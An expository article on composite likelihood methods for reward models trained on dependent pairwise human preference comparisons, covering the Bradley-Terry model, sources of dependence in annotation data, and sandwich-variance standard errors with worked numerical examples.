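# Composite likelihood for reward models and classifiers fitted to dependent pairwise comparisons

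## What is estimated from comparisons, and why is the full likelihood out of reach?

Composite likelihood is a method for fitting a statistical model to data whose parts depend on each other. It multiplies the probabilities of small pieces of the data as if the pieces were independent, instead of computing the probability of the whole dataset at once. Developers of AI language models do much the same, mostly without using the name, when they train a reward model, which is a function that scores a response to a prompt. They fit this function to many human judgments of which response is better. The judgments are not independent because they share prompts, annotators and responses, but the usual training objective multiplies their probabilities anyway. Statisticians have a theory of how this affects an estimate and its error bars. How much of that theory applies to reward models depends on the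 structure of the data and on what the developers estimate from them.

### The data and the Bradley-Terry model

The basic data point is a paired comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgment of which response is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source, and the annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison does not show how much better that answer was.

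The standard model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives every item i a number uᵢ, its item score, and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The log-odds that i beats j therefore equal the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. An older model, introduced by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, uses the normal distribution function in place of σ. The choice between the two hardly matters for a single comparison, but Thurstone's model extends naturally to dependent comparisons.

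Tennis players or universities can each have a score of their own. Responses from a language model cannot, because almost every response is new. A reward model therefore computes the score from the text, as r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. If an annotator preferred response A to response B, that judgment has probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), and training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

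over all comparisons. This is logistic regression. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B) and η holds the weights. The reward difference is then η·[φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)], and the loss is that of an ordinary logistic regression whose input is the difference between two feature lists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. In practice developers train the network behind φ together with η, which makes the regression nonlinear but leaves the loss as it was.

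The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so only those differences can be estimated. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and the constant cancels. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) illustrates the same limit with two drink-tasting studies, which an analyst can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. Reward-model data almost never compare responses across prompts, so any connection between rewards on different prompts comes from the network's shared parameters. Statisticians usually choose the zero by convention, setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human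 preferences, OpenAI's researchers shifted the rewards so that demonstrations written by their labelers had a mean reward of zero. The standard error of a single reward is meaningful only after someone has chosen the zero, so questions about precision are questions about differences between rewards.

### Likelihood, for a hundred judgments and for ten

Suppose 100 people each compare the same two responses, A and B, and 70 prefer A. Write θ for the reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model each judgment is the toss of a biased coin that lands on A with probability p = σ(θ). If the people judge independently, the probability of the data is

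p⁷⁰ (1 − p)³⁰.

With the data held fixed, this is a function of θ called the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that maximizes it. The log-likelihood is 70θ − 100 log(1 + exp θ), and its slope is 70 − 100p. This slope is called the score, which is unrelated to item scores. It is zero at p = 0.7, so the estimate is θ = log(7/3), about 0.85.

Fisher information measures the precision of this estimate by how sharply the log-likelihood curves. It is the expected negative second derivative of the log-likelihood, here 100·p(1 − p), or 21 at the estimate. In large samples the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal with variance one over the information, so the standard error is about 0.22. Reid (2013), in *Aspects of likelihood inference*, gives the general definitions and recalls Ronald Fisher's rule of thumb that a parameter value is implausible if the likelihood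 at the peak is more than 15 times the likelihood at that value. For θ = 0, which means the responses are equally good, the ratio is about 3,700.

The same 100 records could instead have come from ten people who each saw the pair ten times and repeated their first answer, with seven of the ten favoring A. The probability of the data would then be p⁷(1 − p)³. It peaks at the same θ, but the information drops from 21 to 2.1 and the standard error rises to 0.69. The ratio for θ = 0 is about 2.3, so equal quality is plausible. An analyst who multiplied 100 factors would get the right estimate but a standard error that is far too small.

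The second formula is the full likelihood for the ten people, which is the joint probability of all the data, taking their dependence into account. It was easy to write because the dependence was total. Real preference data fall somewhere between the two cases.

### Where the dependence comes from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and warns that these assumptions often fail in practice. Much of the statistical theory makes a similar assumption. Fang and colleagues note that analysts often assume the outcomes are independent given which items were compared.

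Two judgments are dependent if, after accounting for the rewards, learning that one went against the predicted favorite changes the chance that the other will. Two annotators both picking the better response is not evidence of dependence, since the difference in rewards already accounts for their agreement.

One source of dependence is the annotator, since someone who likes long answers more than most people do will lean toward them in every judgment. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give figures for their own dataset, Community Alignment, as well as for PRISM and for HH, a collection of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness.

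| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

HH averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per annotator. How much personal taste matters is harder to say, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, tested whether reward models can predict the judgments of new labelers. The researchers split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's judgments, against 72.4% for labelers whose judgments they had trained on. So most of what the models learned was common to the labelers, though probably not all of it.

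The prompt is a second source of dependence. When ten people judge responses to the same ambiguous question, and the fitted reward is based on the wrong reading of it, all ten judgments will tend to differ from the predictions in the same direction. Community Alignment was designed to include judgments from multiple people on the same prompt, to show how their opinions vary.

Comparisons that share a response are also dependent. If a response contains a false claim that readers notice but the reward model does not detect, it will lose to each of its rivals, and the model will have underestimated the probability of every loss. This dependence can arise without a judge, as in Cattelan's example of contests between animals, where some unobserved strength in one animal affects all of its fights.

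The strongest dependence probably comes from rankings. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers turned each ranking into all the pairs it implied, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. If A ranks above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C. Six separate comparisons among four responses could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are possible for a ranking. The researchers described the comparisons within one labeling task as "very correlated". When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. The dependence is milder in Community Alignment, where each "comparison" is a choice of the best among four responses, which yields three pairs with the same winner.

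These sources overlap. The pairs from one InstructGPT ranking share an annotator and a prompt, and each response appears in several pairs.

### Why the joint probability is hard to compute

Thurstone's model accounts for dependence between comparisons by giving each judge a utility Tᵢ for every item i. Across judges, the utilities follow a joint normal distribution with a mean for each item and correlations between items, so people who like one item may also tend to like another. A judge prefers i to j when Tᵢ − Tⱼ, plus noise specific to that pair, is positive.

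The probability of one comparison's outcome is an area under a normal curve, which any statistics package can compute. The joint probability of two comparisons is harder to compute when they share an item. Suppose three items have independent utilities T₁, T₂ and T₃ with equal means and variances, and there is no pair noise. Item 1 then beats both others with probability 1/3, because each item is equally likely to be the best of the three. Multiplying the probabilities of the two separate wins, each 1/2, gives only 1/4 because it ignores the correlation of 1/2 between T₁ − T₂ and T₁ − T₃, which both contain T₁. In general, computing the joint probability requires integrating a two-dimensional normal density over a quadrant.

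Each further comparison by the same judge adds a dimension to that judge's integral in the likelihood. With n items, a judge who compares every pair contributes an integral of n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. Cattelan works with a survey of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who compared six foreign universities, two at a time, as places to spend a semester. Six universities make 15 pairs, so the full likelihood is a product of 303 integrals, each of 15 dimensions, and maximizing it means recomputing them all for every trial value of the parameters. One deterministic algorithm for such integrals handles at most 20 dimensions and is already very slow at 20, so it could not accommodate a seventh university, which would bring the number to 21. Simulation can handle more dimensions, but it takes computing time and introduces some random error into the likelihood.

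Integrating over the utilities instead of the comparisons, with one university as the reference point, reduces the integral from 15 dimensions per student to five. But a grid with ten points along each dimension still has 100,000 points per student, and each additional university multiplies that number by ten.

In the student survey, the students are independent of each other, so the likelihood splits into 303 separate pieces. Preference data may not split this way. If judgments depend on both the annotator's tastes and the prompt's peculiarities, and many annotators share prompts, then one annotator's judgments depend on another's through the prompts they share. In Community Alignment, a model with a random effect for every annotator and every shared prompt could lead to a single integral with thousands of dimensions if the overlaps connect most of the annotators.

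### Too costly, or unknown

*Parsimonious and Efficient Likelihood Composition by Gibbs Sampling* (Ferrari and Qian, 2015) distinguishes two reasons for giving up on the full likelihood. The first is that the analyst can write it down, but evaluating it takes too much computation. The student survey is one example. Reid gives another from the study of extreme weather, where statisticians know the form of the joint density for any number of measuring sites but cannot compute it for more than three. Better algorithms or more computing power could in principle remove this obstacle.

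In the other case, nobody knows the right joint model, and more computing power does not help. The Bradley-Terry model specifies the probability of each individual comparison but not how the comparisons depend on each other. Suppose again that three responses are equally good. If three unrelated people judge one pair each, all eight patterns of wins and losses are equally likely, including the two circular ones in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. If one person ranks all three, the circular patterns never occur and the other six have probability 1/6 each. Either way, each response has a probability of 1/2 of winning any comparison it is in, so the Bradley-Terry model fits both situations perfectly. A joint model for a real annotation project would have to cover everything between these extremes, and possibly also annotators' fatigue and their influence on one another,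 which Cattelan identifies as gaps in existing models.

Most reward-model data seem to face this second obstacle, that nobody knows the joint model. That is part of the appeal of composite likelihood, which, as Varin, Reid and Firth point out in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, needs assumptions only about the small pieces, not a detailed account of the full joint distribution. If the full likelihood is known but hard to compute, there is a definite best estimate to compare with, so the precision lost by using an easier method is a definite number. When the joint model is unknown, that number depends on which joint model one assumes. Rankings can avoid both obstacles if annotators really do rank in the way the Plackett-Luce model describes, because this extension of Bradley-Terry to whole rankings gives them a joint probability that is easy to compute.

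## What is a composite likelihood, and which kind does reward-model training use?

Bruce Lindsay introduced the term "composite likelihood" in 1988 for a product of probabilities that each describe only part of the data. The analyst chooses some events, such as "A beat B", whose probabilities the model does specify. In the notation of Varin and colleagues, the composite likelihood is

CL(θ) = L₁(θ)^w₁ × L₂(θ)^w₂ × … × L_K(θ)^w_K,

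where L_k(θ) is the probability of the kth event when the parameter is θ, and w_k is a weight of zero or more. An event can be marginal, meaning that it concerns a few observations whatever the others were, or conditional, meaning that it concerns some observations given others. If all the weights are equal, they do not move the maximum and the analyst can drop them.

This definition is so broad that it includes the full likelihood, which *ML, PL, QL in Markov chain models* (2026) points out is a product with a single factor. The main restriction is that each factor must be a probability under the model. The weights must also be fixed beforehand and not depend on θ, a condition that *A Composite Divergence Approach to Robust Multivariate Estimation* (2026) includes in its version of the definition.

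Julian Besag used the method in 1974, before it was called composite likelihood, to study observations on a lattice, such as a grid of plots in which each plant is either healthy or diseased. Each plot's state depends on its neighbors, which makes the joint probability of the whole grid intractable, so Besag multiplied the probabilities of each plot's state given the states of its neighbors. Lindsay, Yi and Sun (2011), in *Issues and Strategies in the Selection of Composite Likelihoods*, credit Besag's paper along with Lindsay's own and a 2004 paper by David Cox and Nancy Reid. They say an analyst who uses the method may lose some precision but can gain speed and some protection against a wrong model.

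### Three products from three comparisons

Suppose a judge compares A, B and C in pairs. A beats B and C, and B beats C. The full likelihood is P(A>B, A>C, B>C), where A>B means "A beats B".

The independence likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the single comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is

P(A>B) · P(A>C) · P(B>C) = σ(u_A − u_B) · σ(u_A − u_C) · σ(u_B − u_C).

The pairwise likelihood takes the comparisons two at a time and multiplies their joint probabilities:

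P(A>B, A>C) · P(A>B, B>C) · P(A>C, B>C).

The pseudo-likelihood, which is Besag's kind, multiplies the probability of each comparison given the other two:

P(A>B | A>C, B>C) · P(A>C | A>B, B>C) · P(B>C | A>B, A>C).

The Bradley-Terry model is enough to compute the first product. The other two also require an assumption about how the comparisons depend on each other. For illustration, suppose that with probability ρ the judge ranks all three items according to the Plackett-Luce model and reads the three answers off that ranking. Otherwise the judge decides each pair afresh. Both routes give the same probability for a single comparison, because the Plackett-Luce model implies the Bradley-Terry formula for any two items, as Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, show. So ρ changes the dependence and nothing else. If the three items are equally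 good, the products have these values:

| | Any ρ | Separate judgments (ρ = 0) | One ranking (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | (3 + ρ)/24 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Independence likelihood | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Pairwise likelihood | (3 + ρ)²(3 − ρ)/1728 | 1/64 | 1/54 |
| Pseudo-likelihood | (3 + ρ)/(8(3 − ρ)) | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The sizes of different products can't be meaningfully compared, since each product is useful only for where it peaks. The pairwise likelihood is 1/64, the square of 1/8, because every comparison enters two of the three pairs and is counted twice. A weight of 1/2 on each factor corrects the double counting. With m observations in a cluster, the corresponding weight is 1/(m − 1), which Varin and colleagues report from work on repeated measurements. In the last column, one factor of the pseudo-likelihood equals 1 because A>B and B>C make A>C certain if the answers come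 from a ranking.

### What "pairwise" means

In machine learning, a pairwise loss compares two items, whereas in composite likelihood theory, each factor of a pairwise likelihood covers two observations. When the observations are themselves comparisons, each factor covers two comparisons, and so up to four responses.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry loss as the most common objective for reward models. Up to a constant factor, that loss is the negative logarithm of a product with one factor per comparison. Reward-model training therefore maximizes an independence likelihood, even though each comparison involves a pair of responses. A pairwise likelihood would require the joint probability of two comparison outcomes, such as A beating both B and C, which the Bradley-Terry model does not specify. If the three responses are equally good, any value from 0 to 1/2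 for that probability is consistent with the model.

Inconsistent naming in the literature makes this hard to see. Cattelan uses "pairwise likelihood" in the statisticians' sense, for joint probabilities of two comparisons. Zhao and Xia split rankings into item-against-item results and call the weighted product of their probabilities a composite marginal likelihood, which is correct but covers both the independence and the pairwise kinds. Often the product has no special name. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), for instance, describes the usual way of fitting a Bradley-Terry model as maximum likelihood under the assumption that all comparisons are independent.

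The description is exact if that assumption holds; otherwise, the product is the full likelihood of a different dataset. *ML, PL, QL in Markov chain models* makes this point about sequences, where a product built from neighboring observations is the exact likelihood for an imagined dataset of separately collected pairs. Similarly, the developer of a reward model fits the real data as if they were an imagined dataset with the same prompts, responses and outcomes, but with judgments that are independent given the rewards.

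InstructGPT's loss is a weighted version. For a ranking of K responses, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* divides the loss by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. Each comparison has weight 1/6 in a ranking of four responses and 1/36 in a ranking of nine, so every ranking has a total weight of 1. Without the weights, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four. The weights limit the influence of long rankings but do not model the dependence between comparisons, since each factor still involves only one comparison.

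### Why dependence does not bias the score

We can trust any of these products because its score has mean zero at the true parameter value. Reid derives this by noting that each term of the composite log-likelihood is the logarithm of a probability or density.

Take one factor, and let p(y; θ) be the probability it assigns to outcome y. For every θ these probabilities add up to 1, so their slopes with respect to θ add up to 0. The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. At the true θ, outcome y occurs with probability p, so taking the mean multiplies by p again:

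E[∂ log p/∂θ] = Σ p · (∂p/∂θ)/p = Σ ∂p/∂θ = 0.

In a single Bradley-Terry comparison, for example, the slope with respect to the reward difference is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss, so its mean is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. The same argument applies to a conditional factor at each value of the observations it conditions on, so the mean slope is also zero when averaged over those values.

The composite score is the weighted sum of these slopes. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms depend on each other, so the composite score also has mean zero. The analyst doesn't need to know or describe the dependence to show this.

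For the judge with three equally good items, the slope of the independence log-likelihood with respect to A's score is the number of A's wins minus 1. If the judgments are separate, the slope is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If they come from one ranking, A is equally likely to finish last, second or first, so each value has probability 1/3. The mean is zero in both cases, but the variance rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the estimate needs a different variance formula from the usual one.

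*Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (2026) does the same with insurance claims. It pools claims that depend on each other when they fall under the same policy, and treats each one as an independent draw from the distribution of a single claim. Since that distribution is correct for each claim, the estimate still converges to the true value. Ignoring the dependence makes the estimate less precise and invalidates the usual standard errors.

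The argument requires that the weights not depend on the outcomes of the comparisons. A fixed weight leaves a mean of zero unchanged, but a weight that depends on the outcome can shift it. InstructGPT's weights meet this condition because the number of responses is set before the labeler ranks them. Discarding comparisons because the favorite lost would violate the condition.

Each factor must also be correct for the population of judgments as a whole. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is 2 for half of the annotators and 0 for the other half. The first response then wins about 69% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.80, not the average of 1. With one pair of responses, this only affects what the estimate means. With many pairs, the averaged probabilities may not fit any Bradley-Terry model, and then the factors themselves are wrong. So "whatever the dependence"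 holds only if the dependence leaves the probabilities of single comparisons as the model describes them, and differences in annotators' tastes can change those probabilities.

Finally, a mean slope of zero at the true value is not enough to find that value. *A Composite Divergence Approach to Robust Multivariate Estimation* adds the condition that the composite likelihood must identify the parameter, meaning that no other value fits the chosen events equally well. In the example with three items, the independence likelihood does not contain ρ, so its slope with respect to ρ is zero at every value of ρ.

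### What each kind can estimate

Varin and colleagues state that the independence likelihood allows inference only about marginal parameters, which are those that affect the probabilities of single observations. For comparisons, these are the item scores or rewards. The independence likelihood cannot estimate a correlation between two judgments by the same annotator, however many annotators there are.

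Suppose that 100 judges each make the three comparisons, that the items are known to be equally good, and that ten of the judges give circular answers. The independence likelihood is (1/8)¹⁰⁰ for every ρ. The other two products both peak at ρ = 0.6. The full likelihood also peaks there, because circular answers have probability (1 − ρ)/4, which equals the observed 10% when ρ is 0.6. This exact agreement is due to the model's simplicity. In general, the kinds of composite likelihood give different estimates from the same data, with different precision.

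A pairwise likelihood can estimate item scores and dependence together, as long as the dependence parameters affect the joint probabilities of two comparisons. In the survey of Vienna students that Cattelan analyzes, each student's 15 comparisons form 105 pairs, so the pairwise likelihood replaces one 15-dimensional integral per student with up to 105 two-dimensional ones, which are far easier to compute. *Scalable composite likelihood inference for directed probit networks* (2026) uses a similar construction for networks. It fits one group of parameters to the two possible links between the same two nodes, and three further parameters to pairs of links that share a node, much as two comparisons can share a response.

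A pairwise likelihood needs correct joint probabilities as well as the correct probabilities for single comparisons that the independence likelihood needs. A mistake in the assumed correlation can distort the item scores too. One way to avoid this is to estimate in two steps. Varin and colleagues describe a study of repeated counts that first estimated the regression parameters from the independence likelihood and then the dependence parameters from the pairwise likelihood. In the study's simulations, this lost little precision compared with estimating all the parameters together.

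A pseudo-likelihood can also estimate both kinds of parameters, but it uses conditional probabilities. The probability that A beats B usually changes when we condition on the judge's other answers. A reward model is supposed to predict the probability without that conditioning, since a new comparison normally arrives without the same judge's other answers. This makes the pseudo-likelihood a less natural choice for rewards.

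The independence likelihood is a reasonable choice if a developer wants only the rewards. It estimates the right quantity under the weakest assumptions about dependence. It ignores correlation, but that matters mainly when the developer needs error bars or wants to know how much annotators differ.

### Quasi-likelihood and estimating equations

Robert Wedderburn introduced quasi-likelihood in 1974, and Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced generalized estimating equations for correlated responses in 1986. Both methods are related to composite likelihood but start from means and variances instead of probabilities. *A Compound Logistic Regression Model for Binary Responses* (2026) explains that generalized estimating equations use only these first two moments of the data. For comparisons that end in a win or a loss, generalized estimating equations with a working assumption of independence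 are the same as the score equations of the independence likelihood. Some statisticians also use "quasi-likelihood" to mean a composite likelihood, as in *ML, PL, QL in Markov chain models*.

A loss that counts a tie as half a win is not strictly a composite likelihood. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use such a loss to rank language models from the verdicts of AI judges. If p is the modeled probability of a win, each tie contributes the factor √(p(1 − p)). This cannot be the probability of a tie, because at p = 1/2 a win, a loss and a tie would each have probability 1/2, and the three would sum to more than 1. *OSCAR* therefore calls its objective a quasi-likelihood when ties are present. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reward-model training that handles ties the same way, by averaging the log-probabilities of the two possible winners. The slope of such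 a loss still has mean zero if p equals the average result with ties counted as one half.

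## Why is the estimate approximately normal, and what is its variance?

The composite score has mean zero at the true parameter value, so an estimate that sets the observed score to zero should land near that value. The estimate's typical error depends on how much the score varies from one dataset to the next and how steeply it changes with the parameter. The standard proof shows that the estimate is approximately normal, with a variance that combines these two quantities.

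### From the score to the estimate

Suppose the data consist of n independent clusters, for example n prompts with several judgments each. Let u_g(θ) be the composite score of cluster g, which is the sum of the slopes of the log-probabilities of its comparisons, and let U(θ) be the sum of these scores over all clusters. The estimate θ̂ solves U(θ̂) = 0. Write θ₀ for the true value. Reid (2022), in *Topics in Likelihood Inference*, gives the argument in a few lines. Over a short distance the score is nearly a straight line, so

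0 = U(θ̂) ≈ U(θ₀) + U′(θ₀)(θ̂ − θ₀),

and solving for the error gives

θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ [−U′(θ₀)]⁻¹ U(θ₀).

The error is the score at the true value divided by the steepness of the score, and both are sums over independent clusters. By the law of large numbers, the steepness −U′(θ₀) is close to n times its mean for one cluster. That mean is the sensitivity matrix H. By the central limit theorem, U(θ₀) is approximately normal with mean zero and variance nJ, where the variability matrix J is the covariance matrix of one cluster's score. Putting the two together,

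θ̂ − θ₀ is approximately N(0, H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n).

Comparisons within a cluster can depend on each other in any way, because the central limit theorem requires only that the cluster totals be independent. Statisticians call H⁻¹JH⁻¹ the sandwich variance. Its inverse, G = HJ⁻¹H, is the Godambe information, which replaces Fisher information.

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, let x be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, y the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and p the modeled probability of a win. Then H is the mean over clusters of Σ p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and J is the covariance matrix of Σ (y − p)x, where both sums run over the comparisons in a cluster.

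Azadbakhsh, Gao and Jankowski (2018) justify the straight-line approximation for the independence likelihood in *Multiple Comparisons using Composite Likelihood in Clustered Data*. They first show that the log-likelihood has a peak close to θ₀. At a distance of M/√n from θ₀, the log-likelihood differs from its value at θ₀ by a random amount proportional to M, minus a loss proportional to M². For large M the loss outweighs the random amount in every direction, so there must be a peak within that distance. The bend in the score then contributes an error of order 1/n, which is negligible next to the main error of order 1/√n. In general there could be other peaks, but the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with a weighted sum of features is concave, so it has only one.

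### Why H and J usually differ

For a full likelihood, H and J are equal. The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 for every θ, so their second derivatives, like their slopes, add up to zero. The second derivative of log p is p″/p − (p′/p)². Taking the mean removes the first term and leaves

E[(∂ log p/∂θ)²] = −E[∂² log p/∂θ²].

This is the second Bartlett identity. The left side is J and the right side is H, so the sandwich variance reduces to H⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information. A single Bradley-Terry comparison satisfies the identity, since its curvature and the variance of its slope are both p(1 − p).

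The independence likelihood multiplies many such factors, so H is the sum of their curvatures. J is the variance of a sum, so it includes the covariances between factors as well as their variances. When every weight is 1, the variances add up to H, so J − H consists entirely of covariances and is zero if the comparisons are independent.

Those covariances can have either sign. Suppose each annotator ranks three equally good responses, and the analyst keeps only the comparisons of A with B and B with C. A beats B and B beats C in one of the six possible rankings, whereas independent judgments would produce that pattern a quarter of the time. The two outcomes therefore have a correlation of −1/3. The estimated reward difference between A and C is the sum of the estimated differences for the two pairs, and their errors partly cancel because they are negatively correlated. The true variance is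 two-thirds of the variance calculated assuming independence, so the usual standard error is about 22% too large. More often, the comparisons in a cluster push the estimate in the same direction, and the usual standard error is too small.

Multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not change the sandwich variance H⁻¹JH⁻¹. Doubling them doubles H and quadruples J, and these changes cancel. The inverse of H alone would halve, as if the dataset had doubled in size.

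### Two hundred prompts, five annotators each

Suppose a developer compares two systems on 200 prompts, and five annotators judge each prompt. The first system wins 60% of the judgments, and any two judgments on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. This correlation would arise if the first system's win rate varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The parameter θ is the log-odds of a win, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

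Each prompt's score is its number of wins minus 5p, so

H = 5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2,

J = 1.2 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64.

The factor of 2.2 is the variance inflation factor, which equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m judgments per cluster with correlation ρ, because each judgment is correlated with m − 1 others. The variance of the estimate is J/(200H²), or 0.0092, which gives a standard error of 0.096. An analyst who assumed independence would use 1/(200H), or 0.0042, and report a standard error of 0.065. The resulting nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 81% of the time. The 1,000 judgments carry about as much information as 455 independent ones.

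Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. In Reid's example of 100 observations with a correlation of 0.1, the true standard error of the mean is 3.3 times the usual one. For the ten people who each repeated their first answer ten times, the correlation is 1 and the true variance is 10 times the usual one.

The formula also shows what additional annotators can achieve:

| Design | Judgments | Standard error of the log-odds |
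|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 annotator each | 200 | 0.144 |
| 200 prompts, 5 annotators each | 1,000 | 0.096 |
| 200 prompts, 20 annotators each | 4,000 | 0.084 |
| 200 prompts, unlimited annotators | unlimited | 0.079 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 annotator each | 1,000 | 0.065 |

With 200 prompts, adding annotators cannot bring the standard error below 0.079, because the prompts themselves are a sample. If new prompts cost no more than new judgments, it is better to spread the judgments over more prompts, at least for estimating an overall win rate.

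Ignoring correlation can also change the conclusions of a real study. Azadbakhsh and colleagues analyzed repeated measurements of depression in 33,636 older people and tested all 21 differences between the effects of seven health factors. They found 15 differences when accounting for the correlation between measurements of the same person and 18 when ignoring it. In one of their simulations with correlated data, ignoring the correlation gave at least one false finding in 34% of datasets. Using the sandwich variance reduced this to 6%, where the target was 5%.

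### What the proof requires

The most important condition is having many independent clusters, not just many comparisons. HH has only 115 annotators, so if all judgments by one annotator may be dependent, the central limit theorem applies to a sum of at most 115 independent terms. The number of clusters needed depends on the data. The simulation with the 34% error rate used a skewed distribution, and for that distribution Azadbakhsh and colleagues needed about 3,000 clusters to bring the error rate close to 5%, even with the sandwich variance.

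The simplest proofs also assume that cluster sizes are bounded. Hansen and Lee (2019), in *Asymptotic Theory for Clustered Samples*, relax this condition for a broad class of estimators, including the maximizer of an independence likelihood. Clusters may differ in size and grow with the dataset, but the largest cluster's share of the data must shrink to zero for the estimate to converge. Their theorem for approximate normality also requires, among other conditions, that the square of the largest cluster's size become negligible relative to the total number of observations. Moderate variation in cluster size does little harm. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, 500 clusters of between 10 and 50 observations should normally be fine.

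The number of clusters can be a poor guide to precision when their sizes are very uneven. Hansen and Lee describe a dataset in which half the observations stand alone and the rest belong to large clusters, with identical observations within each cluster. If there are 10,000 observations with variance 1 and the large clusters have 100 observations each, there are 5,050 clusters in total, but the mean is only as precise as the mean of 198 independent observations, because the 50 large clusters contribute almost all of the variance. The analyst doesn't need to know how fast the error shrinks, because Hansen and Lee prove that an estimate's error divided by its sandwich standard error is approximately standard normal whatever the rate.

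Cluster sizes may also be random. For the insurance claims in *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models*, convergence requires the number of claims per policy to have a finite mean, and normality also requires it to have a finite variance. If cluster size is related to the outcomes, the pooled data overrepresent large clusters, which changes what the estimate means.

The composite likelihood must also identify the parameters. In the Bradley-Terry model, H has no inverse until the analyst fixes the zero of the item scores, so *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) uses a generalized inverse and the sum-to-zero convention. Even then, if one item wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its score increases, and no finite estimate exists. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that a finite estimate exists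 exactly when, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

Finally, the log-probabilities must be smooth functions of the parameters, and the true parameter value must not lie on the edge of the allowed range. The Bradley-Terry model with a fixed list of features meets the smoothness condition because σ has bounded derivatives of every order. The features also need finite moments so that H and J exist.

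### Three ways for a dataset to grow

The normal approximation is a limiting result, and the proof above covers the limit in which the number of clusters grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. This case applies to a developer who collects judgments on more and more prompts to compare the same few systems. Formally, it also applies to one who fits 4,096 weights to fixed features. In practice, however, the number of parameters must be small relative to the number of clusters, and 4,096 weights are too many when the clusters are 115 annotators.

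The number of items can also grow with the data, as on a leaderboard that keeps adding language models. Each new item adds a score to estimate, so the matrices H and J grow too, and an argument that treats them as fixed no longer works. As Fang and colleagues recount, Simons and Yao proved normality in 1999 for the case where every item is compared with every other, and Gao and colleagues proved it in 2023 for random schedules with far fewer comparisons.

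*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) extends such results to a composite likelihood. The analyst splits independent rankings of a few items each into all their pairs and treats the pairs as independent comparisons. When all sets of items are equally likely to be ranked, the largest error among the item scores tends to zero if the number of rankings per item grows faster than (log n)³, where n is now the number of items. The proof of normality requires growth faster than (log n)⁸. For 1,000 items, these expressions are about 330 and 5 million, so the conditions are better read as technical requirements of the proof than as advice on sample size. Normality also requires that the items appear about equally often, though some imbalance is allowed. Even an item with many comparisons has an accurate score only if its opponents do, and errors in the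 scores of rarely compared opponents can bias it.

A confidence interval for a parameter shared by all comparisons may need a bias correction as well as the right variance. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) adds shared effects such as home advantage to the model and lets the number of teams grow. The estimated team strengths have a normal limit centered on the truth, but the limit for the shared effect is off center. Every game provides data on the shared effect, so its standard error shrinks faster than those of the team strengths, and the small biases from estimating so many strengths are not negligible by comparison.

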